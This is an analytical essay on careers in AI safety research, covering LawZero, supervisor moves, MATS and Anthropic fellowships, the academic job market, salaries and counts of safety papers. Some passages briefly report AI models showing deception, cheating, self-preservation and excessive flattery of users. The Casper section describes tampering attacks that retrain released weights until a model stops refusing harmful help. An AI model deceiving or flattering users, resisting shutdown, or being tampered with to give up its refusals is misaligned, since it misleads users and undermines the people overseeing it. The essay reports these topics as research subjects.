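Little evidence shows how the decision affected the doctoral students Bengio had in 2023. One hint of a wider change at Mila is that a student of Pierre-Luc Bacon, another professor there, writes on Mila's website, "These days I work on technical AI safety". "These days" suggests that the student changed topics during the PhD without changing advisors. Bengio's example may have made that easier to propose, though by then a student could have found encouragement in many other places.

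In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that Mila had helped to develop. LawZero is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that estimates how likely claims are to be true and doesn't act on goals of its own. Bengio wrote in *Introducing LawZero* that he founded it in response to evidence of deception, cheating and self-preservation in the newest models. By January 2026 his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because his research pointed to a technical solution, he told Fortune (2026).

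LawZero started with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million, according to Waters's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). That is about $2 million per researcher, but it also has to cover computing and probably several years of work. The donors included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, which have both funded safety PhDs as well. A young researcher in Montreal can now hope to work on Bengio's ideas as an employee, and might reasonably prefer a salary to a student stipend.

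The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems* reported that Bengio planned to step down as Mila's scientific director to concentrate on LawZero. He is still a full professor at the University of Montreal, so he can in principle supervise students, and LawZero is close enough for them to work with its staff. It is unclear how many students he will take. Applicants for autumn 2027 have to send Mila a supervision request by 1 December 2026, and naming only him would be risky.

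### Whether willing supervisors are disappearing into industry

One commenter on Gleave's essay complained that many of the academics willing to supervise safety PhDs were "evaporating into industry positions". Bowman is one example. To find out how common his case is, one could start with 80,000 Hours' *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*, which lists 58 people by research area. It uses a broad definition of who could supervise a safety dissertation, much as Casper did, and includes the statistician David Blei and Chelsea Finn, who works on robotics.

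The list is out of date in places. In November 2025 it still listed Bowman at NYU and Krueger at Cambridge. It also lists Greg Durrett at the University of Texas, but *Greg Durrett*, a page about his research group, is now on an NYU website.

| Supervisor | University on the list | Current position | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Bowman | NYU | Anthropic, on leave from NYU | To a company |
| David Krueger | Cambridge | Montreal and Mila | To another university |
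| Greg Durrett | Texas at Austin | NYU | To another university |
| Yoshua Bengio | Montreal | Montreal and LawZero | Added a non-profit |
| Zhijing Jin | Toronto | Toronto | None |

Only one of these five has moved to a company. Five people out of 58 are too few to estimate a rate, especially since three were included because their moves were already well known. But they do show that someone listed at the wrong institution has not necessarily left for industry. NYU also replaced some of the expertise it lost, since 80,000 Hours lists Durrett and Bowman in the same research area, techniques for improving human feedback.

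New supervisors are also appearing. Jin was a doctoral student when she won her Buterin Fellowship in 2022, and Tim Rudner, another assistant professor at Toronto, includes AI safety among his interests (Trinity College, Cambridge's *Tim G. J. Rudner*). A new assistant professor can't immediately replace a senior one, who has more grants and whose recommendation letters carry more weight, but may have more openings for students.

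A proper test would count doctoral places instead of professors. Bowman is still officially an associate professor, so a count of job titles would miss the loss. Bengio could keep his post and still admit fewer students than before. Some professors also work closely with companies without leaving their universities. Roger Grosse, whom the list places at Toronto, was first author of a 2023 paper with Bowman and a large group of Anthropic researchers. The commenter may be right that the supply is shrinking, but the list isn't enough to confirm it.

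Whether a particular supervisor has a place next year and expects to stay matters more to an applicant than the number of supervisors. Websites are unreliable even about open places. In September 2026, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* page still carried a notice that Emma Pierson, a Berkeley professor, would be taking students in autumn 2025. If a professor allows applicants to write before admission, it makes sense to ask about places, whether the professor expects to stay, and who would take over supervision if the professor left.

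## Short research programs such as MATS

Students who can't find an alignment supervisor at their university can get a few months of supervision elsewhere. MATS, a non-profit with offices in Berkeley and London, pairs participants, whom it calls fellows, with experienced researchers for ten to twelve weeks. The placement isn't part of a degree. The program began in late 2021 and had 631 alumni by August 2026, according to MATS.

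The next cohort runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027. MATS will pay each fellow $6,400 a month, cover housing, meals and travel, and provide up to $16,000 a month for computing on its technical tracks. Fellows can apply to stay for another six to twelve months at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of those who apply succeed. With the longest extension, a fellow spends well over a year on research, which is more than a fifth of the median time to complete an American doctorate in computer science.

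### How MATS chooses fellows

Applicants to MATS first choose broad tracks. The autumn 2026 program had seven, including empirical research, theory, policy and biosecurity. People who passed the first stage then applied to streams, each led by one or more mentors with a research agenda. MATS's *Autumn 2026* compares this to applying to PhD supervisors.

According to an unsigned analysis of selection at MATS (2026), about 2,200 people applied to the summer round. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short and scored the rest. About 600 then applied to mentors, and about 120 received offers. That is one offer for every eighteen applicants, compared with one for every eight applications to computer science PhDs. The gap per person is wider, because most PhD applicants apply to several departments.

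For empirical research, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the model left the research score unchanged if an applicant's experience was directly relevant to the chosen streams, but multiplied it by 0.85 if the experience was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant.

Suppose two doctoral students would each get 8 out of 10 for research and 7 for everything else. One studies language models and gets 0.5 × 8 + 0.35 × 7 + 0.15 × 7 = 7.5. The other studies medical images, which count as distant in the scoring model, so the research score falls from 8 to 4.8 and the total to 5.9. Students whose research is furthest from safety therefore find it hardest to get in.

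These scores only weakly predict who does well afterwards. Information in the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. MATS found that a coding test that predicted admission had almost no correlation with the ratings. Mentors rate only people who got in, which weakens any such correlation, but a rejection is still poor evidence that someone would do bad research. Repeat applicants did better than first-time applicants, mostly because they were more likely to get past the early stages.

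A reference from someone at an AI safety organization helped applicants more than any other kind. A student whose only referees are professors outside the field is at a disadvantage, and attending one short program can give a student a reference for the next.

### What fellows do

Fellows normally work 40 hours a week, including at least one hour with their mentor, which is twice the minimum Gleave recommends. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps them plan and deal with obstacles.

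How much fellows decide about their projects depends on the stream. Mentors from Anthropic pitch projects at the start, and fellows spend about a week trying them out before stating their preferences. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and fellows choose how to pursue it. One biosecurity mentor gives fellows a lot of freedom to define their own project. Fellows on assigned projects get less practice coming up with research ideas, which Gleave considers the main thing a PhD teaches.

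Fellows usually submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at a symposium. MATS reports more than 215 publications and 17,000 citations. That is roughly one publication for every three alumni, though several fellows may share a paper and the newest alumni have had little time to publish.

One of the papers, from 2023, addresses a common obstacle in interpretability, which is that a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Hoagy Cunningham and his colleagues trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. These features were easier to interpret than those from other methods. The topic suits a short program because researchers can study it in a small open model.

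### Before a PhD

Someone who hasn't started a PhD can use a short program to try research and earn a recommendation from a person who knows the field. The summer cohort finishes in August, months before American departments close their applications. The autumn 2026 cohort ends on 4 December, so a mentor has about nine weeks to get to know a fellow before writing a letter. Fellows who start in January 2027 will be too late for this winter's applications but can apply the following December.

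MATS is an imperfect way to try out life as a PhD student. Gleave estimates that testing an idea can easily take six months, so the main program may end before a fellow knows whether the idea is good. The extension is a better trial, but a fellow who enjoys having a research manager and a cohort working on the same problems may be less happy in a department without either.

### During a PhD

Enrolled students can do the summer program between academic years. The autumn and winter programs overlap with semesters, so a student would usually need a leave of absence, as with the OpenAI Safety Fellowship. MATS sometimes lets exceptionally strong candidates with other commitments work 20 hours a week, but not those who need a J-1 visa to work in the United States.

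MATS reported that 48% of participants in winter 2023–24 were studying for a bachelor's degree, master's degree or PhD. Among applicants, the share at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28% over four cohorts, then fell to 8% in summer 2026. The fall is probably not real, because the education levels listed for that summer add up to only 75%, compared with about 100% previously. MATS may have changed the question or lost some answers.

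ERA, a similar program in Cambridge, England, publishes short profiles of its fellows. Five of the 30 people in *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* were doctoral students. Of the 24 in *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*, one is clearly a doctoral student.

Some of these students chose a project close to their PhD research. Ben Slater, who uses ideas from psychology to improve tests of AI systems, studied how language models might use an understanding of people's minds to manipulate them. Ari Deller, a philosophy student who works on knowledge and ethics, is trying to define "harmful manipulation" for AI governance. Students could turn projects like these into dissertation chapters without changing advisors.

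Others chose projects further from their own subject. Adam Dionne models collective behavior in ants, cells and centipedes at Harvard, and his ERA project was about safety frameworks for future AI firms. Puria Radmard was doing a PhD in computational neuroscience at Cambridge when he joined ERA to study deceptive misalignment in language models. He also co-led a team at Meridian Impact that studied whether a model's chain of thought accurately reflects how it reaches its answers. The UK AI Security Institute funded some of that team's work. Radmard did this research alongside his degree, and his profile doesn't indicate that his dissertation changed.

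First-person accounts by PhD students who changed their dissertation topic are hard to find. The closest is by Johannes Treutlein, one of the first Buterin fellows. He spent the summer of 2022 at MATS under Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and started his PhD at Berkeley that autumn. MATS almost certainly wasn't why he was admitted, because American departments had closed their applications the previous winter.

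MATS affected what Treutlein worked on. In MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, he writes that the program "worked as a matchmaker between Evan Hubinger and me", and that he would have found it harder to join Hubinger's projects without it. He and Hubinger wrote a paper together on the risks of using AI systems as predictors. A follow-up paper in 2023 was about rewarding honest predictions when a prediction can affect the outcome. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may cause depositors to withdraw their money, so a system rewarded for accuracy could benefit from making the forecast come true.

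When Treutlein received the Buterin award, he listed his subjects as robust objectives and learned optimization, so MATS gave him a new problem within alignment. He joined Anthropic in 2024, about two years after he enrolled, and still works there. Hubinger had also moved there. Treutlein's profile doesn't mention a finished doctorate. The contact he made that summer may have helped him get a job more than it shaped a dissertation.

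### Instead of a PhD

The usual arguments for skipping a PhD are stronger if a few months at MATS can lead to the same job as a PhD. Joseph Bloom, who has a double degree in computational biology and statistics, studied interpretability at MATS under Neel Nanda and now heads the model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute. Nina Panickssery attended MATS in summer 2023, and her paper on steering a language model won an award at a large conference on language processing. She then joined Anthropic, where she was a potential mentor for its 2026 fellows.

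MATS's profiles of Bloom and Panickssery don't mention a doctorate. Bloom leads a team, the kind of role for which Gleave recommends a PhD. But MATS chose the two for its homepage from more than 500 alumni, so their careers don't show how often alumni without a doctorate do as well.

Anthropic's own program is a more direct route into a company. It began in March 2025 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, aimed mainly at mid-career professionals, according to Anthropic. The 2026 version lasts four months, may be extended and pays $3,850 a week in the United States. Applicants must be fluent in Python but don't need a PhD, machine learning experience or published papers, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). Fellows mostly use public models, as in the OpenAI Safety Fellowship.

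Sam Bowman and Ethan Perez, who both left NYU for Anthropic, were also potential mentors in 2026.

| | Length | Pay per month | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 | Housing, meals, travel; up to $16,000 a month for computing |
| MATS extension | 6–12 months | $7,680 | Mentoring and computing |
| Anthropic fellows, 2026 | Four months | About $16,700 | About $15,000 a month for computing and other research costs |
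| Median US research assistantship, 2025 | Nine months a year | $3,050 | Usually tuition |

An Anthropic fellow earns as much in just over seven weeks as a research assistant on the median stipend earns in nine months. MATS pays about twice as much per month as the assistantship, not counting housing. A doctoral student on leave would earn more in either program, but the assistantship can continue for years and comes with a degree.

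According to Anthropic's posting for the 2026 cohorts, over 40% of earlier fellows received a full-time offer. Anthropic reports hiring over 35%, so if both figures cover the same people, most who received an offer accepted it. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* gives a range of 25% to 50% for offers, which may reflect differences between cohorts.

Anthropic doesn't report how many of the people it hired were doctoral students. It looks for applicants interested in a full-time job there, so a student whose advisor approves a four-month leave may not come back. Many international students will find it hard to apply because Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows and requires full-time work authorization in the United States, Britain or Canada.

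### What alumni surveys can show

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 72 of them (46%) replied. About 20% of the respondents, roughly 14 people, had PhDs. That is too few to tell whether a doctorate made much difference to what people got from the program.

A later MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. Asked how the program had helped, 32 named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger resume, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor and 13 individual support from staff. In an unsigned analysis of the survey, MATS concludes that alumni named skills less often than connections and resumes, but skills rank first in the analysis's own table. Still, resumes, connections and references made up 75 of the 126 answers. A doctoral student who already knows how to do research may find those the most useful part of the program.

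The surveys probably make MATS look more effective than it is. Alumni with a good safety job have more reason to reply than those who left the field, and respondents can only guess what they would have done without MATS. Some would have worked on alignment anyway. In winter 2023–24, when participants could give more than one answer, 24% said they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said they might have done it with one, and 21% said they might have taken a non-alignment job at a technology company.

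The analysis also has a table of employers in which some answers are probably miscoded. The table puts all 18 respondents in one cohort at frontier labs and 94% of them at AI safety organizations. These categories can overlap, but the analysis gives much lower figures for safety organizations elsewhere.

MATS most recently reported that 75% of alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. It had earlier reported 80% for those who finished before 2025. The share may have dropped because jobs became harder to get or because MATS counted differently. MATS didn't explain in either announcement how it traced alumni or whether it counts doctoral students writing safety dissertations as working in the field.

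### How many people finish these programs

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring evidence posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research programs this year. It also reports that many programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants, a figure from the reviewer's own unpublished research.

The review doesn't break the total down by program. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. If each had about 120 fellows, MATS would account for about 360 people, leaving at least 1,640 for all the other programs. It would take more than 50 cohorts of ERA's size, 24 to 30 people, to reach that number. The estimate is more plausible if it includes large remote or part-time programs, whose graduates may have had much less supervision.

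It probably also counts some people more than once. Jazon Szabo, for example, who has a PhD in alignment from King's College London, had completed MATS and another program, LASR, before joining ERA in summer 2026. At least five of ERA's 24 fellows that summer list another AI safety or governance program.

The estimate is hard to reconcile with the success rates that programs report. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites a separate compilation in which about 80% of alumni from several programs stayed in the field, but warns that the number may be unreliable. If 80% of 2,000 graduates found safety jobs in 2026, the field would need 1,600 openings. McAleese counted only about 600 technical safety researchers in 2025.

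McAleese's totals imply growth of about 26% a year, or around 160 new posts, which would mean more than twelve graduates for each. The competition is probably less severe, because his count misses many researchers, some graduates are counted more than once, and people leaving existing jobs also create openings. If the field were three times as large and a quarter of the graduates were repeats, there would still be about three people for each new post. Some of them won't be looking for work yet, though, because several ERA fellows are undergraduates and many graduates will return to a degree first.

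Employers are mainly short of senior people, and research managers are especially scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and found that organizations with few experienced researchers want recruits who can contribute without much supervision. The review also predicts that demand for junior researchers will fall as AI improves.

Doctoral students may have an advantage over people who have only completed a short program, because a PhD gives them years to learn to work independently. For the same reason, a PhD is a reasonable next step for someone who finishes MATS without a job offer.

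## The academic job market for people with safety dissertations

Students who want to stay at a university after a safety dissertation usually look for a tenure-track post, a junior professorship that can become permanent after a review, typically in five to seven years. Stephen Casper, one of the first Buterin fellows, went on the job market in autumn 2025 and is now an assistant professor at Harvard. His case is the best documented because he described his plans in public several times before he knew the outcome.

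### Stephen Casper's route to a policy school

In June 2026 Casper told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that he got into safety in 2018 by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He concluded from it that he could do more good in AI than in biotechnology, and he "pretty quickly cast all [his] plans aside". His publication list is consistent with this account, as it includes a paper on editing the human genome. The Harvard Crimson (2020) reported that in December 2020 he was studying AI safety at Harvard and hoped to be in graduate school the next year. His fallback was to work for a few years as a machine-learning engineer.

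Casper was a PhD student at MIT by November 2021, a year before ChatGPT. His doctorate overlapped with his residency at the UK AI Security Institute. In April 2025 SCAI listed him as both an advanced PhD student and a research resident. By December 2025 he described himself on his website as a final-year student, listed the institute among his former employers and said he was looking for "CS and Policy professorships". He had his PhD by June 2026, after less than five years. Harvard Kennedy School now lists him as an assistant professor of public policy and an affiliate of Harvard's engineering school.

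Casper's dissertation is on model tampering. Researchers usually test a model's safety by giving it prompts and checking whether it produces harmful answers. In a tampering test, they also change the model's activations or its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, and check again. A model that refuses to help with a weapon may start helping after a little retraining on harmful data, which anyone can do once a developer has published the weights. Casper also used these attacks in training to make models keep behaving well when someone tampers with them.

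A computer science department could judge that work easily. But about half of the 18 items that Casper's website lists for 2025 concern governance, including a survey of public opinion and papers on audits and risk tiers. He told Shapira that in 2022 and 2023 he came to see governance as the bigger bottleneck, and that it now takes up about half of his research.

Casper's favorite example is image generation. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 with filtered training data and several other safeguards, and he says he has never found an online community that regularly used it for deepfakes. Stable Diffusion, a comparable model that anyone could download, came out four months later, and non-consensual pornography spread anyway. He concludes that one company's safe system does little to make the world safe. He also opposes research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators'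 goals, partly because he worries more about the companies that control such systems than about the systems going rogue.

Shapira objected that Casper assumes people will get another chance after a mistake, which a superintelligent system might not give them. The deepfake example doesn't resolve this objection, since society can still respond to deepfakes, but it helps explain why someone with a technical dissertation would want to work among policy scholars.

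Casper's move to a policy school is poor evidence that computer science departments reject safety candidates, because he was looking for both kinds of post and doesn't seem to have said where he applied, who interviewed him or what offers he had. That winter the Kennedy School was advertising a post in technology and public policy, open to any rank. AcademicJobs' *Technology and Public Policy Search (open rank)* lists a doctorate, interdisciplinary ability and experience of public or policy engagement among the requirements. Casper met the last two and was still finishing his doctorate, though this may not have been the search that hired him.

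He was also an unusually strong candidate. By Shapira's count, he had 61 papers and 5,000 citations in June 2026. A student with four good papers on tampering shouldn't expect the same result.

### Zhijing Jin and other new professors

Zhijing Jin, another of the first Buterin fellows, reached the market two years earlier. Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Zhijing Jin will become Assistant Professor at the University of Toronto* (2024) announced her appointment in computer science on 15 July 2024, in the year she finished her PhD. She was due to start in July 2025 and spent time in between as a postdoc at Max Planck, which explains why Schmidt Sciences' *Zhijing Jin* still lists her as an "incoming" professor. By August 2026 she was in the post, according to University of Toronto's *Zhijing Jin*.

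Jin describes her work differently to different readers. In the University of Toronto's *New faculty spotlight*, she says she chose language processing as an undergraduate "without a second thought" because she loves languages. Safety comes second, as a response to the changes language models are bringing. Her main subject in the spotlight is causal reasoning, which she hopes will help explain how models reach decisions. In the Future of Life Institute's *Zhijing Jin*, she writes of "potentially catastrophic risks from superintelligent AI misalignment".

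Both accounts may be sincere. But in the second she mentions programmers handing coding tasks to AI, so she probably wrote or revised it well after winning the award in 2022, and it can't show what she thought before ChatGPT. A committee with no interest in safety could have hired her for her work on language, which is what matters for the job market.

Tim Rudner, also at Toronto, is an assistant professor of statistical sciences. He works on safety and governance, but also on the statistical foundations of generative models, according to Trinity College, Cambridge. It's unclear when Toronto hired him. Shi Feng, who was a postdoc in Sam Bowman's circle at NYU, is now at George Washington University.

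Casper, Jin and Rudner work in three different kinds of department, and each has a second subject that would fit there even if nobody else cared about safety. That may be the most useful thing an applicant can learn from them. A candidate who works only on, say, deceptive alignment might not find a department as easily.

Casper and Jin were also unusual in getting professorships around the time they finished their PhDs. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* shows where 218 assistant professors hired by computing departments in 2025 came from. Recent postdocs made up 38%, people from other schools 34%, and new PhDs only 17%. Most safety candidates should probably expect to do a postdoc first.

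### The searches nobody hears about

Any list of safety professors leaves out everyone who applied for a year or two and then took another job, because universities announce their hires but candidates rarely make their rejections public.

The Buterin class of 2022 partly avoids this problem, because the Future of Life Institute chose its eight members before their career outcomes were known. Two of them, Casper and Jin, are now professors, at least two went to companies, and one is still finishing his PhD. But there is no record of how many wanted to be professors. If only Casper and Jin applied for faculty jobs, everyone who tried succeeded. If everyone but the current student applied, fewer than a third succeeded. In either case, the eight wouldn't be typical, because a panel picked them from a large field.

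Nobody can say whether a safety dissertation helps or hurts an academic career, because the data needed to tell doesn't seem to exist. It would have to include everyone who finished a safety dissertation in a given year, the jobs they applied for, and a comparison group with similar publications in other parts of machine learning.

### Risks that researchers describe themselves

The best first-hand evidence about career risks comes from *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, mainly about the narrower problem of what stops them from doing research with human participants.

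In an interview, one doctoral student described an advisor who wanted to improve benchmark scores and achieve AGI. The student planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the result look like an ordinary AI dissertation. Another student, in a very theoretical group, avoided human studies partly because she feared colleagues would stop taking her seriously as a theorist. She also expected them to dismiss such studies as "woman" research. In both cases the pressure came from people close to the student, years before any hiring committee would see the work.

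The survey results are more reassuring. Respondents rated how much each barrier had affected them, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Career impact averaged 0.93, compared with 2.6 for lack of time and 2.3 for lack of funding. But Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI, so they would have missed most people who had already given up on the field. The career rating was also about running human studies, so a low score doesn't show that safety research as a whole is a safe career choice.

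People also complain from experience about a lack of computing power. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* reports that its author lost several ideas this way. A student in the study by Bo and colleagues, however, put the cost of a computational project at "less than a thousand dollars per paper". At the chip price assumed earlier, $1,000 would run eight chips for about two days, which is far too little to train a large model.

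Casper chose a subject he can study using models that anyone can download, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In one of his 2025 papers, he and a large group of co-authors tested whether filtering dangerous material out of the training data makes a model harder to misuse later, which required training models from scratch. A new professor without such collaborators might have to leave that question to someone else.

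Researchers can also lose funding partway through. One told Bo and colleagues about a fully developed plan for a neuroscience study of how people work with AI, costing about $300,000, that the researcher couldn't run after losing a major grant. Donors are no more dependable than other funders. The Future of Life Institute, for example, paused the Buterin program.

A student's main risk is losing funding before finishing the degree. A professor has to keep raising money for the other people in the lab, and the best protection is to have several funders. Jin holds a chair from CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, and also has support from Schmidt Sciences, so she could lose one funder and still have a lab.

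### Risks that other people point out

Observers often warn that safety methods go out of date quickly. Casper's methods changed several times during his PhD. He co-wrote a survey of interpretability in 2022, then worked on red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) in 2023, on making models forget dangerous knowledge in 2024, and on tampering after that. Throughout, he was trying to find and remove harmful behavior that ordinary tests miss, and a committee could see that as one research program. A student who specialized in a single technique would be at greater risk of their expertise becoming outdated.

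Casper doesn't seem worried about his methods becoming obsolete. He told Shapira that if safeguards for open models became ten times more resistant to tampering in the next few years, he might leave technical work and do only governance. Unlike most computer scientists, he has a job that allows this.

He also points to the AI failures of 2025, such as ChatGPT's excessive flattery of users and the chatbot Grok's praise of Hitler. He says that by the end of 2023, researchers already understood these problems well enough to prevent them. If so, two-year-old methods can still be useful. His claim also suggests that companies' failure to apply known methods is sometimes a bigger problem than a shortage of papers. This is a difficulty for researchers whose careers depend on publishing.

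A worry that is harder to answer is that AI will take over much of the research before a new professor's tenure review. Casper's review will probably fall between 2031 and 2033. He calls himself "anti-timelines" because he expects managing AI risk to be a permanent job, like dealing with crime, and thinks years will pass between AI becoming able to do most work and actually doing it. His argument is stronger for governance than for technical research, since software can change how a laboratory works faster than how a legislature works.

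Outsiders also raise recommendation letters as a risk. Academic committees want letters from senior people whose judgment they trust, and many experienced safety researchers now work at companies. Several people whom Bo and colleagues interviewed doubted the neutrality of company research, and a committee might also doubt the neutrality of a letter from a company. This is speculation, since letters are confidential and there seems to be no public case of a candidate losing a professorship over one.

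Casper had many academics he could ask for recommendation letters. His advisor, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, is a professor at MIT, and his co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, David Krueger and Stuart Russell. A student whose advisor has left for a company would benefit from publishing with another professor before the final year. It would also help if a recommender at a company had been a respected academic, as Bowman was.

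### Fewer posts and more candidates

The risk that faculty hiring will shrink is the best supported by data. In the 89 computing departments that reported to the Computing Research Association every year, the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6% in 2025. Promotions can't explain the whole drop, because the numbers of associate and full professors also fell. All three had never fallen in the same year since the series began in 2020. There were still 20% more assistant professors than in 2020.

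Departments tried to hire 388 assistant professors in 2025 and hired 303. The most common reason for failing to fill a post of any kind was that candidates turned the job down, which departments reported for 45 of 98 unfilled posts. They reported being unable to find a suitable person for only 21. So the strongest candidates still had a choice of jobs, even as the total number of professors was falling.

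The same departments expected to have 1,645 assistant professors the following year, up from 1,475. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* calls this 11.5% growth in hiring, but the table counts people in post, so the figure is a forecast of growth in the total number of assistant professors. That forecast looks optimistic after a year in which the total fell. The survey also misses some departments, as its response rate in the United States has averaged 73%, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025).

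Advertised faculty posts also seem to have fallen. Wills (2024), in *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches*, counted 865 tenure-track posts at 423 institutions for 2024. AcademicJobs gives a figure of 588 for 2026, which would be a fall of 32% in two years. The comparison is rough because AcademicJobs is reporting someone else's review, which may have used a different method. AcademicJobs also reports that nearly half of the posts are in AI-related fields, which would leave fewer than 300 that best suit an AI safety candidate.

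The departments in the Computing Research Association's survey awarded a record 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2025, 16% more than the year before. Some of these graduates will still be looking for posts in 2027 or 2028, after a postdoc. The number of new doctoral students fell by 15% in 2025, so the number of graduates should fall in the early 2030s. Someone who starts a PhD in 2027 may therefore have less competition, though that will help only if universities are still hiring.

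Cuts to US research funding make academic job prospects less certain. Donna Ginther, who studies scientific labor markets at the University of Kansas, told Undark in June 2025 that the immediate effect would be "less science". An engineer at Rutgers described a "huge oversupply" of PhDs for academic posts, even before counting the cuts' later effects.

Funding cuts can hurt early-career academics both before and after they are hired as professors. A university that loses grant income may postpone a search. If it does hire, the new professor still needs outside grants to pay research assistants.

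Universities have also been freezing hiring. The American Economic Association (2025) surveyed 239 economics departments. About 30% of chairs reported a hiring freeze, and more than half of those freezes had begun that year. Computer science attracts more students and outside money than most subjects, so its departments may have fared better, but a university-wide freeze would apply to them too. According to Higher Ed Dive, many institutions in 2026 expected deficits for the next financial year, and layoffs of staff and faculty continued.

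Some candidates can also apply to policy schools. The Harvard Kennedy School is looking for a senior professor of technology and public policy, and is particularly interested in computer scientists. A recent graduate with a dissertation on AI safety is unlikely to get the job, because the post is tenured and the school wants someone who can use technology to improve public institutions.

### A professor's salary and a company's

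The median newly hired assistant professor at an American computing department earned $128,000 for nine months in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries*. The top tenth earned more than about $152,000. Professors can often add summer pay from grants, and the median salary would be about $171,000 if paid at the same rate for twelve months.

Frontier labs' offers to individual researchers rarely become public, and shares can make up much of an offer's value. But Anthropic publishes what it pays fellows in its four-month program, which doesn't require a PhD. That figure gives a conservative minimum for comparing lab pay with academic pay.

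| Position | Published pay | Pay per month |
|---|---|---|
| New postdoc in computing, 2025 | $63,004 for nine months | $7,000 |
| MATS extension, 2027 | $7,680 a month | $7,680 |
| New assistant professor in computing, 2025 | $128,000 for nine months | $14,200 |
| Anthropic fellow, 2026 | $3,850 a week | $16,700 |

Anthropic's trainees therefore earn about 17% more per month than a typical new professor. A permanent researcher there presumably earns much more. If that researcher's salary is $300,000, as assumed earlier for the Buterin donation, the professor's nine-month pay is less than half of it.

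Only the richest companies pay new PhDs much more than universities do. Employers in general expected to pay new engineering PhDs an average of $117,375 in 2026, and computer science PhDs slightly more, according to VnExpress' *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026*. A new professor earns about that much in nine months. People who could get a job at a frontier lab give up the most pay by staying at a university, and they include many of the strongest safety candidates.

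Casper probably never seriously considered the higher salary. According to his Harvard profile, he "never has and never will work for big tech". He told Shapira that people who join AI companies to solve alignment understand the danger of powerful optimizers but don't see that the companies are optimizers too.

A candidate without that objection still has to consider the years before a professorship. The most common route is a postdoc, which pays less per month than a MATS extension and less than half as much as Anthropic's training program.

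## Whether university departments have changed what they study

Casper's and Jin's university appointments are little evidence about what whole departments study. Conference papers are better evidence because there are so many. In 2026 researchers released a dataset of all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences, had accepted since 2019. They classed 2,328 of the papers as AI safety research.

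| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The sharpest change came between 2023 and 2024. The conferences were also growing, but that explains only a small part of the increase. If safety had kept its 2022 share of papers, there would have been about 118 safety papers in 2025, roughly 626 fewer than there were.

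### How far to trust the count

A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: safety (risks from frontier systems and misalignment), truthfulness and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. A paper on bias in hiring software should therefore count as ethics and fairness, and one that explains a medical classifier's decisions as truthfulness and explainability.

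The dataset's makers acknowledge that these boundaries are fuzzy. They have published their instructions to the model and its reasoning for each paper, but they give no error rate. In 2022 the model labeled 1.0% of papers as safety, so it wrongly gave that label to at most about 1% of papers that year. The same error rate would produce about 120 false safety papers in 2025, far fewer than the 744 the model labeled as safety. The rate may have risen, though, because many more papers are now about language models, and an abstract about making a chatbot more dependable is harder to classify than one about recognizing cats.

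It is less clear which kinds of safety research grew. *Whose Safety?*, the study of conference papers, found a shift away from interpretability, which together with related work was the largest group in 2020. The newer dataset shows nearly the opposite trend, with interpretability overtaking adversarial robustness as the largest area in 2023. One reason may be that the newer dataset counts some explainability research outside safety. The early numbers are also small, with only 26 safety papers in 2020.

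Over all eight years, the dataset includes 657 papers on interpretability and 457 on alignment training. It includes only 34 on scheming and deception and nine on control, Jenner's subject at Google DeepMind, although safety researchers discuss these topics a great deal. Much of the research on them comes out as preprints, reports or workshop papers, which the dataset leaves out.

The dataset doesn't divide papers between universities and companies, but its makers searched the full texts for a list of safety organizations and funders. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. Even if no paper is counted twice, those three companies contributed to only about a tenth of the safety papers. Most of the rest are probably from universities, though some could be from other companies.

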